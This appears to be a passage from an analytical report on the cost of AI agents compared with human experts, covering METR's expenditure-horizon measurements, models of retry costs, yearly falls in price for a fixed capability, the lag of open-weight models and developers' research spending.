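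The costs are also estimates. For most runs METR recorded only the total number of tokens, so the critic multiplied that total by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. This method could greatly overstate the cost of agents that mostly re-read cached text. It would put the 300-call run on Fable 5.2 in the worked bill at about $1,080 instead of $17. The critic's estimates agreed reasonably well with the few exact costs METR had recorded, so the error in METR's data is probably much smaller. Any remaining error of this kind makes agents look too expensive. For example, OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice Anthropic's own.

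Estimates of the human cost probably make agents look too cheap. METR thinks it overestimates how long its tasks take an expert, because the people it hires know less about the background of each task than someone who does such work every day. An employee who already knows the code might need half the time, which would double the agent's cost relative to the employee's. METR's tests also accept work that an employer might not. In a March 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

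Suppose all three corrections apply in full, so that failures double the cost per success, an experienced employee would need half the time, and half of the successes are unusable. The cost of agents would then rise from 3% to 24% of the cost of people, not counting the time someone spends checking the agents' work. The exact figure is doubtful, but it is fairly safe to conclude that agents are cheaper on well-specified tasks in software, machine learning and security that take a person hours. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so they can't establish the ratio for projects that last weeks.

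### When do retries cost more than a person?

An agent with a low cost per attempt can still have a high cost per success, which Cunningham (2026) calls cost-of-pass in *Metrics of Agent Ability*. On tasks well beyond its horizon, an agent fails most of the time, so its cost per success can grow quickly, as an illustrative model shows.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its 50% horizon, and its chance of success halves with each additional h. On a task of length T, the chance of success is

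p = 2^(−T/h),

and the agent needs 1/p, or 2^(T/h), attempts on average. If each attempt costs a fraction r of the human price for that task, the expected cost of a success, as a share of the human price, is

R = r × 2^(T/h).

The agent and the person cost the same when R is 1, which happens at T/h = log₂(1/r). With r at 3%, that is about 5.1 horizons.

| Task length, in horizons | Chance of success | Average attempts needed | Expected cost, as a share of the human price |
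|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 6% |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 12% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 24% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 16 | 48% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 96% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64 | 192% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 256 | 768% |

In this model, making an agent more reliable helps much more than making it cheaper. Halving the cost of each attempt raises the length of the longest task worth giving to the agent from 5.1 to 6.1 times its horizon. Doubling the horizon doubles that length, from about 10 hours to about 20 for an agent that starts with a two-hour horizon.

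An operator can make one attempt and pay a person if it fails, instead of retrying until the agent succeeds. This costs r + (1 − p) of the human price on average. That is below the full price whenever p is greater than r, so the limit is again about five horizons. The savings shrink near the limit, from 47% on a task of one horizon to about 3% on a task of four.

Splitting the job helps more, when possible. A task eight times as long as the agent's horizon would cost 768% of the human price if the agent had to complete it in one go. If an operator can divide it into eight parts and check each separately, each part takes two attempts on average and the whole job costs 6% of the human price. Some work can't be divided this way. METR's long tasks, for instance, resemble debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem.

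The model assumes that attempts are independent, but real agents often fail the same task every time. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its performance on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the operator of such an agent allows up to five attempts per task, and the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. It would then complete about 66% of all the tasks, compared with 97% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success. Each task would cost about 8% of the human price and each success about 12%, double the figure in the table. The agent would still be much cheaper than a person on the tasks it can do, but on the tasks it always fails, more attempts would only add to the operator's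 losses.

The model also sets the cost of recognising a failure at almost nothing, which is wrong when an expert has to judge the result. If checking each attempt costs 10% of the human price, r effectively rises from 3% to 13%, and the limit falls from 5.1 horizons to 2.9. Most of the expense is then the reviewer's time, so a cheaper AI model would barely help.

How quickly success declines with task length is also uncertain. If the chance of success were 2^(−(T/h)^0.6), which falls more slowly on long tasks, the break-even point would be around 15 horizons. But a slow decline may just mean that some long tasks are easy for agents and others are impossible. Retrying would then help little with the impossible ones, even if the average success rate were high.

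### The budget at which people become the better buy

The cost ratio suits tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Much research and engineering has no finish line, because a program can always run a little faster. For this kind of work, METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. In the notation that Cunningham uses, if s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that an agent and a human reach by spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is

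sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)},

which is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well. With less money the agent is the better choice, and with more money the person is. The measure relies on a pattern that METR and others have seen repeatedly, in which agents make quick progress at first and then slow down sooner than people do.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

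To estimate the cost of progress made by people, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record since January 2025, then raised those estimates by 58% to match what the contributors remembered. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

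The true figure could be much higher, because the estimate leaves out most of the work behind the research papers that contributors drew on. It also excludes background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

METR then had six models try to beat record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model fees and chip rental combined. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The reruns confirmed none of the apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the training time by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1%.

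These horizons depend heavily on what METR assumes about people:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure is an extrapolation of the curve for Opus 4.8 beyond the end of the run, because METR did not allow any agent to spend that much.

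On the middle assumption, people would have achieved a 1.5% improvement for about $3,750. If Opus 4.8 used its full $10,000, it cost almost three times as much. Much of the difference between this result and the 3% on METR's ordinary tasks comes from the chips used for experiments, which made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. If the share was the same at Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300, the model accounted for only $330 to $990, or 10 to 30% of the human price. The human contributors spent little on chips and often used just one. METR ignored their chip costs, which came to $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all of their records.

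Cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons much, however. METR found that the agents mostly adjusted settings and soon ran out of good ideas, so their curves rose early and then went almost flat. Making every experiment cheaper shifts a curve to the left, but the height of a nearly flat curve determines where it crosses the human line, so the crossing point barely moves.

METR explains this with an analogy to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the rest, so running it a second time doesn't double the harvest. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher. This is another case where further attempts are not independent, because a new run will often find the same improvements as the last one.

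Some of the agents' gains also had little practical use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that provided about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others, such as freezing part of the model just before training reached the required accuracy, because they were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. But he praised GPT-5.5's redesign of the program's data loading, which the model devised after studying the timings in its own training logs.

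A sensible buyer would spend less on an agent than the expenditure horizon. They would stop once another dollar would achieve more with a person, which happens well before the agent's and the person's total achievements are equal. METR calls the money saved by that point the cost saving. It is smaller than the horizon when the agent's progress slows gradually as spending rises, but similar to it when the agent makes nearly all of its progress at the start.

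METR's experiment tested agents working alone. Most researchers use AI as an assistant, and a person who gives the agent only the parts it does well could outperform either one working alone. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR has not measured a curve for people and agents working together. An earlier METR study found that people sometimes do worse with AI help than without it.

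### What newer models have achieved

METR's experiment did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* did, in 153 runs on a related contest, where the aim is to improve the method that adjusts a model during training. A lower score is better. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290, and the best human result was 2,600. The share of that gap each model closed shows how far it got towards the human result:

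| Model | Gap closed within 24 hours | Gap closed by the best result | Days of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's experiment. Part of its lead came from running longer, but it was already well ahead after one day. It then doubled its progress, so its curve flattened later than METR's results for older models would suggest. The expenditure horizon depends largely on the height of the curve, so newer models probably have longer horizons than the $3,300 METR measured.

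Prime Intellect reports tokens but not dollars, so its results can't show how much longer. Fable 5's best run used about 800 million tokens. These would cost at least about $800, not counting any chips, even if all of them were cache reads, the cheapest kind of token, at the model's original price of $1.00 per million.

The models may also have memorized some of the answers. When METR started agents from an old speedrun record, Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements that people had published later. The gap in Prime Intellect's contest also consists of progress people had already made, and some of their methods may have been in the models' training data.

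If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. Cunningham notes that the ratio of a person's spending to an agent's for the same score would still be useful.

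## How quickly does an expensive capability become cheap?

The comparisons between agents and people all used prices from a particular time, and those prices don't last. A job that needs the most expensive model this year may need only a much cheaper one next year, which helps buyers who want a fixed result. But the most a customer can spend on one task keeps growing, because newer models can make use of more computation, so buyers who always want the best result pay more.

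### Why the same result gets cheaper

The price of a task is the product of four things:

price per task = tokens per task × computation per token × cost of computation × markup,

where the markup is the ratio of the list price to the serving cost. Because the four multiply, halving any two of them cuts the price to a quarter.

Developers reduce the number of tokens a model uses by training it to reason more briefly. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which was much less wordy than Sonnet 3.7. Computation per token falls when a smaller model can do the work of a larger one. Developers can achieve this through distillation, in which a frontier model writes out its reasoning on many problems and a smaller model is trained to imitate it. Better serving software also helps. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once,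 which is quicker than generating them one by one. New chips lower the cost of computation, and competition reduces the markup.

### What a fixed score costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark records, and the cheapest provider's price for each model from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. They had 138 of these costs for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 21 for SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software. Their third test was a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

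They then fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time,

where logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit gives more weight to a gain from 90% to 95% than to one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient c captures how the price changes over time among models with the same score. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a sensible buyer would not choose it.

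Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in price came from algorithmic progress, meaning every technical improvement other than better chips. They used open-weight models, whose trained parameters any company can download and host. Competition should therefore keep the price of these models close to the cost of serving them, and a fall in price should mean that serving has become cheaper. They divided this fall by the improvement in chips, about 1.4 times a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Comparing the fall for all models with the fall for open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition on prices.

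| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Due to algorithms | Due to chips | Due to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| AIME (mock) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. Their estimates of the effect of competition are uncertain. On GPQA-Diamond, the confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap almost completely, so competition may have had no effect on that benchmark.

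SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three tests to the work of a long-horizon agent, but the evidence for its estimate is the weakest. The estimate uses 13 data points, and its interval runs from a 32-fold fall in cost each year to a rise of almost 50%. The 5-to-10-fold rate therefore comes mainly from models answering science and mathematics questions, and applying it to agents that work for days is an extrapolation.

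How quickly the price falls also depends on the level of performance. Among the models with the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest scores. This suggests that prices fall fastest soon after a capability first appears.

Earlier work at Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given capability fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. This didn't account for reasoning models generating many more tokens per question. Epoch now considers the estimate poor evidence, partly for this reason and partly because models tuned to the benchmarks could have distorted it.

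### Prices fall when new models arrive

A customer who stays with one model sees almost none of these savings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared two weekly price indexes from February 2024 to October 2026. The matched-model index, which tracks the price of the same model from week to week, did not fall. The hedonic index, which uses a regression to estimate what a fixed level of quality costs each week, whichever model provides it, fell by about 70% a year, a factor of 3.3.

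*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that between January 2025 and July 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell about seven times as fast as a matched-model index would show. Such an index tracks only price changes on existing models, but prices fell mostly in steps, in the months when new models came out. A company that has built a product on one model must therefore test and adopt a successor to get the lower price.

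The 70% rate is slower than the one Gundlach and colleagues found, but it measures something different. It tracks the price per token, gives more weight to the models customers use most, and holds speed and context length constant as well as capability. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because many of them moved to more capable models.

Token prices that ignore quality are much less informative. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) both start from GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in 2020. The first reports a 600-fold fall by February 2025, and the second a 60-fold fall by July 2026. The figures differ because the first comparison ends with a very cheap Google model and the second with a more capable OpenAI model.

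### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

Ord's analysis of hourly costs is related to his broader argument about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it practise tasks and reinforcing whatever works. He argues that this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, which customers then pay for on every run.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a model. In OpenAI's published curves for its o1 model, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more training. Ord concludes that progress will increasingly depend on spending more per run, which will be a lasting economic burden.

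In its reply of February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and can be expensive at first, but disagreed that they stay expensive. Its main example is the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so a nearly ninefold reduction in tokens cut the cost roughly threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, at the low end of the 5 to 10 times a year that Epoch considers the general trend.

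Epoch illustrates the trend with a hypothetical AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, initially at a cost of $50,000. If the price fell by a factor of 10 each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell by a factor of 5 each year, it would be $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, the curves have few data points, and training methods have probably improved a lot since o1. In one study Epoch cites, added training raised scores more than twice as steeply under one method as under another.

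The FrontierMath comparison involves only two models and a fairly low score, but it agrees with the larger datasets. It is good evidence against the claim that the cost burden persists. Later price drops don't help a buyer who needs each new capability as soon as it exists, because that buyer always pays the launch price.

### Are the cheaper models as good as they look?

Comparing prices at a fixed score means assuming that two models with the same score can do the same work, which Epoch itself gives reasons to doubt. Distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks, so their scores may overstate how useful they are. They also tend to cope less well with unfamiliar situations.

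In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of its index in which 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. Tuning to public tests could explain the wider gap, but so could the new tests being harder, since easy tests hide differences between strong models.

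A cheaper model can also match an older flagship on average and still lack an ability that long runs need. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much per token. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including 7 of the 10 that measure agentic and professional work. But on a test of recalling details from very long texts, it scored 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5%. An agent on a long job has to work from a transcript of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so this weakness could matter more than Luna's higher scores on those seven benchmarks.

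A third concern is model size. Epoch thinks there is probably some number of parameters below which a model can't be a strong general agent, however well its developer distils it. If so, the price of agentic work would eventually stop falling so fast. Results for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, are consistent with this. It scored 36 on the new index, against 58 for the leader, but completed only 20% of the tasks in a test of long scientific workflows, against 63% for the best model. The gap is wider on agentic work, though a better small model could still close it.

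The price of a given level of capability has fallen for some agentic work. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks such as analyses that draw on thousands of files, Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task. Six weeks after Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a clearly higher score for Opus 5 at $17.79 per task. At its second-highest effort setting, Opus 5 still beat Fable 5 and cost $14.26 per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. That is 36% less than Fable 5 cost.

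### Why the top bill keeps rising

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold per year, even though the price of reaching any given score fell. In their example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement in score takes 100 times as much inference, so the best score costs 10 times as much. The range is rough because each test had only five to seven record-setting models.

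Higher spending also accounts for some of the measured progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant on GPQA-Diamond, scores improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests.

Anthropic's Fable models show the same pattern over five months. The table gives their average cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort. The older and newer versions of the index contain different tasks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

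| Model | Release date (2026) | List price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per task, older index | Cost per task, newer index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | $10 / $50 | $3.14 | Not available |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10 / $50 | $3.76 | $12.99 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | $8 / $40 | Not available | $26.54 |

The $3.76 comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) and is slightly higher than paddo's figure. Without the cut in the price of cache reads, it would have been about $5.16. With Fable 5.2, every token price fell another 20% but the cost per task doubled, so the model must have used about 2.5 times as much computation per task, measured at constant prices. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average of 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13 minutes for similar models.

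The same release also made older capabilities much cheaper. CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking computing costs, lists the results for all five effort settings:

| Fable 5.2 effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | $3.10 |
| Medium | 56 | $3.80 |
| High (the default) | 62 | $9.08 |
| Extra high | 62 | $14.83 |
| Max | 65 | $26.54 |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1's highest score at any setting was 50, at $10.85 per task. Ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 beat that score at its lowest setting for 71% less. It scored higher still at its highest setting, but the last three points nearly tripled the cost.

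The cost per task can differ even more between developers. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the index at $1.27 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04, about eight times as much, and Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 at maximum effort and scored lower than both. A customer who looked only at the most expensive model would have greatly overestimated the price of near-frontier performance. These figures are averages over many kinds of task, and the models' ranking varies by kind.

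### How far behind are open-weight models?

The developer of a closed model sets its price and decides who may use it. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and hosting companies can compete on price. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore another measure of how quickly a capability spreads.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average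 gap, so the lag for any single model is very approximate.

The lag varies widely by skill, which the average doesn't show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber skills. Artificial Analysis's results from October also suggest a wider gap than a four-month lag implies. The best open-weight model in its comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download. The best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Haiku 5.5. On the test of scientific workflows, the best of them completed 13% of the tasks.

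Most of the strongest open-weight models need far more hardware than an ordinary person owns. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card, which cost less than $2,500, matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3, from July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. It has not listed a newer estimate for gaming cards, and the 2025 estimate predates agents that work for days.

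Open-weight models are even further behind unreleased models. Epoch compares release dates, but a developer has a model before the public does. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, and open-weight models catch up four months after release, people who rely on open weights are seven months behind the developer. Anthropic, for instance, gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months before it released Fable 5. The partners' price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times Fable 5's launch price.

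### From $100,000 to $1,000

Suppose an agent can do a certain task today for $100,000. If the price falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it reaches a budget B from a starting price P is

t = ln(P/B) / ln(g).

Going from $100,000 to $1,000 is a hundredfold fall. It takes ln(100)/ln(5), or about 2.9 years, at 5 times a year, and exactly 2 years at 10 times a year. The other measured rates give a much wider range:

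| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | Time from $100,000 to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Lowest-scoring models on GPQA-Diamond | 8.7 years |
| 3.3 times | Hedonic index of token prices | 3.8 years |
| 5 times | Low end of the general trend | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | High end of the general trend | 2.0 years |
| 31 times | Highest-scoring models on GPQA-Diamond | 1.3 years |

Nobody has measured these rates on tasks that cost anywhere near $100,000. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the median model on the price frontier cost 8 cents to run on GPQA-Diamond. The price of a real task would also stay the same for months, then drop when a suitable new model came out.

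The formula covers only the cost of running the model. Suppose $70,000 of the $100,000 is spent on chips for experiments, and chip prices fall by 30% a year. That share is at the low end of what METR saw in its speedrun test. After two years at the fastest general rate, the cost of running the model drops from $30,000 to $300, but the experiments still cost about $34,000. The cost of the whole task would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000, unless agents learn to use fewer or smaller experiments.

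### More access for everyone, and new capabilities for the richest

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less computation, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of computation yields higher performance, so actors who could already afford the old level can exceed it. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew the same distinction for the amount of data needed to train a model.

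In Pilz, Heim and Brown's example of training costs, the largest investor reaches a new capability first. As efficiency improves, an actor with a moderate budget reaches it too, and actors with small budgets follow later. By then, larger budgets buy higher performance. A large investor is therefore likely to be the first to discover a dangerous capability, even if many others can reproduce it later.

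The same reasoning works for the cost of running a model. If two actors have budgets B₁ and B₂ for a task that neither can yet afford, the poorer one gets it later than the richer one by

ln(B₁/B₂) / ln(g).

The delay between two actors depends only on the ratio of their budgets and how fast prices fall, not on the starting price. An actor with $1,000 is 2 years behind one with $100,000 if prices fall 10-fold a year, and 2.9 years behind if they fall 5-fold. Faster price declines shorten this delay but never remove it. At 10-fold a year, by the time the poorer actor can afford a task, the richer one can use $100,000 to buy work that would have cost $10 million two years earlier.

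The delay applies only to tasks that start out too expensive for the poorer actor, so it doesn't affect runs like AISI's $10 hacking attempts.

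## What does a developer's research spending buy that customers cannot?

Research spending, which covers researchers, experiments and training runs, buys a developer a lead over all of its customers, including those who can afford prices that others can't. The developer can use a model before selling it, and can use its chips to find out how to build the next one.

### How the money divides

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 42% of its 2025 outlay on computation for research and training, and 28% on running models for customers. The estimate relies on press reports of projections that Anthropic made near the end of the year. Epoch also broke down the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

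| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computation for serving | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
| **Total** | **$9.7 billion** | **$314 million** | **$312 million** |

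Anthropic's accounts became public in autumn 2026, when it prepared to sell shares. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) included the third-quarter figures. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025, and made up about 55% of operating costs.

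That $18.8 billion covers both research and serving, but the total limits how much could have gone to each. In 2025, on Epoch's figures, serving cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving would have cost $19.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing. Serving must therefore have become cheaper relative to revenue. If it cost 40 cents per dollar, $5.5 billion was left for research and training, and if it cost 25 cents, $10.5 billion was left. Either amount is more than Anthropic spent on research computation in all of 2025.

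OpenAI is larger, but its public figures are less detailed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These totals don't separate research from serving.

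Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went on research and training. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. OpenAI's business has changed too much since then for these proportions to be a guide to 2026.

### Earlier models, cheaper tokens and more chips

A developer can use a model as soon as it has trained it, while customers have to wait for a release that may never happen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. Over the same period, a subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens from the best public model. A company could instead buy 31 million output tokens at Fable 5.2's list price for $1,240, but it could not buy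 access to the unreleased model.

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof was found with an unreleased research version of Claude. Some internal models may stay internal because many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the most capable ones are safe to release.

Developers also pay less for the same tokens. According to an earlier post by Parekh, Anthropic's computing costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third. These costs include research, so serving alone cost less. Anthropic's researchers can therefore probably run a model for about half of what customers pay on average, or less. Their discount from the list price is larger, because subscribers and big customers bring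 the average price below it.

However, the developer gets this discount only if the chips would otherwise be idle. When customers want more computing than a developer can supply, internal use costs the developer the revenue it would have earned by selling that computing. Anthropic may have been in this position in the third quarter of 2026. It blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost more than its usual supply.

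When chips are scarce, it helps to have reserved them in advance. By November 2, Anthropic had made purchase commitments and signed leases worth about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year. It had only $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. According to Epoch AI, a developer can commit to more than it has because banks and investment funds pay for the equipment upfront, in return for the developer's promise of long-term payments. The chips and buildings serve as collateral, and a supplier that benefits from the deal takes on part of the risk. Few customers could raise money on this scale, though the commitments pay for serving customers as well as for research.

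No single developer controls the supply of AI chips, so a customer with enough money can still rent them elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving combined. That is equivalent to roughly 2 to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of a world total of about 20 million.

Chips matter most for experiments. The agents in METR's speedrun test had 32 chips each, and testing an idea on a model of frontier size takes many more. At the illustrative rate of $3 per chip per hour, renting a thousand chips for a week costs $504,000. An outside company might be able to afford that, but it would still lack the developer's training data, internal software, unreleased models and records of which ideas have failed.

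### What $2,400 a day buys

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. At Fable 5.2's prices, $2,400 would pay for about 140 of the 300-call runs in the worked bill. Some researchers used up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

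This is a lot of money per employee but not much for a large developer. A thousand researchers at the median would use $600 million worth of AI a year, less than 2% of OpenAI's costs in 2025. A large bank or drug company could afford the same usage for its best researchers, though only with models that developers have released.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success costs about as much as 1.3 attempts in monitoring and 4 in serving code, plus the cost of the time someone spends finding the failures.

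These success rates are low compared with some test results. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models had an estimated 80% success rate on jobs that take an expert 14 hours. Those tasks have a clear goal and an automatic check, which much research work lacks. The rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If they keep the hardest jobs for themselves, agents' success rate across all research would be below 46%. The rise from 23% understates the progress if researchers have been delegating harder jobs as agents improve.

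### Is AI speeding up the next model?

Developers hope that each model will speed up research on the next. Agents write code, run experiments and monitor training, so researchers finish a better model sooner, and the company then uses that model for the same work. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as the company's core business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

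The most detailed outside evidence that such a loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

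METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR was very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

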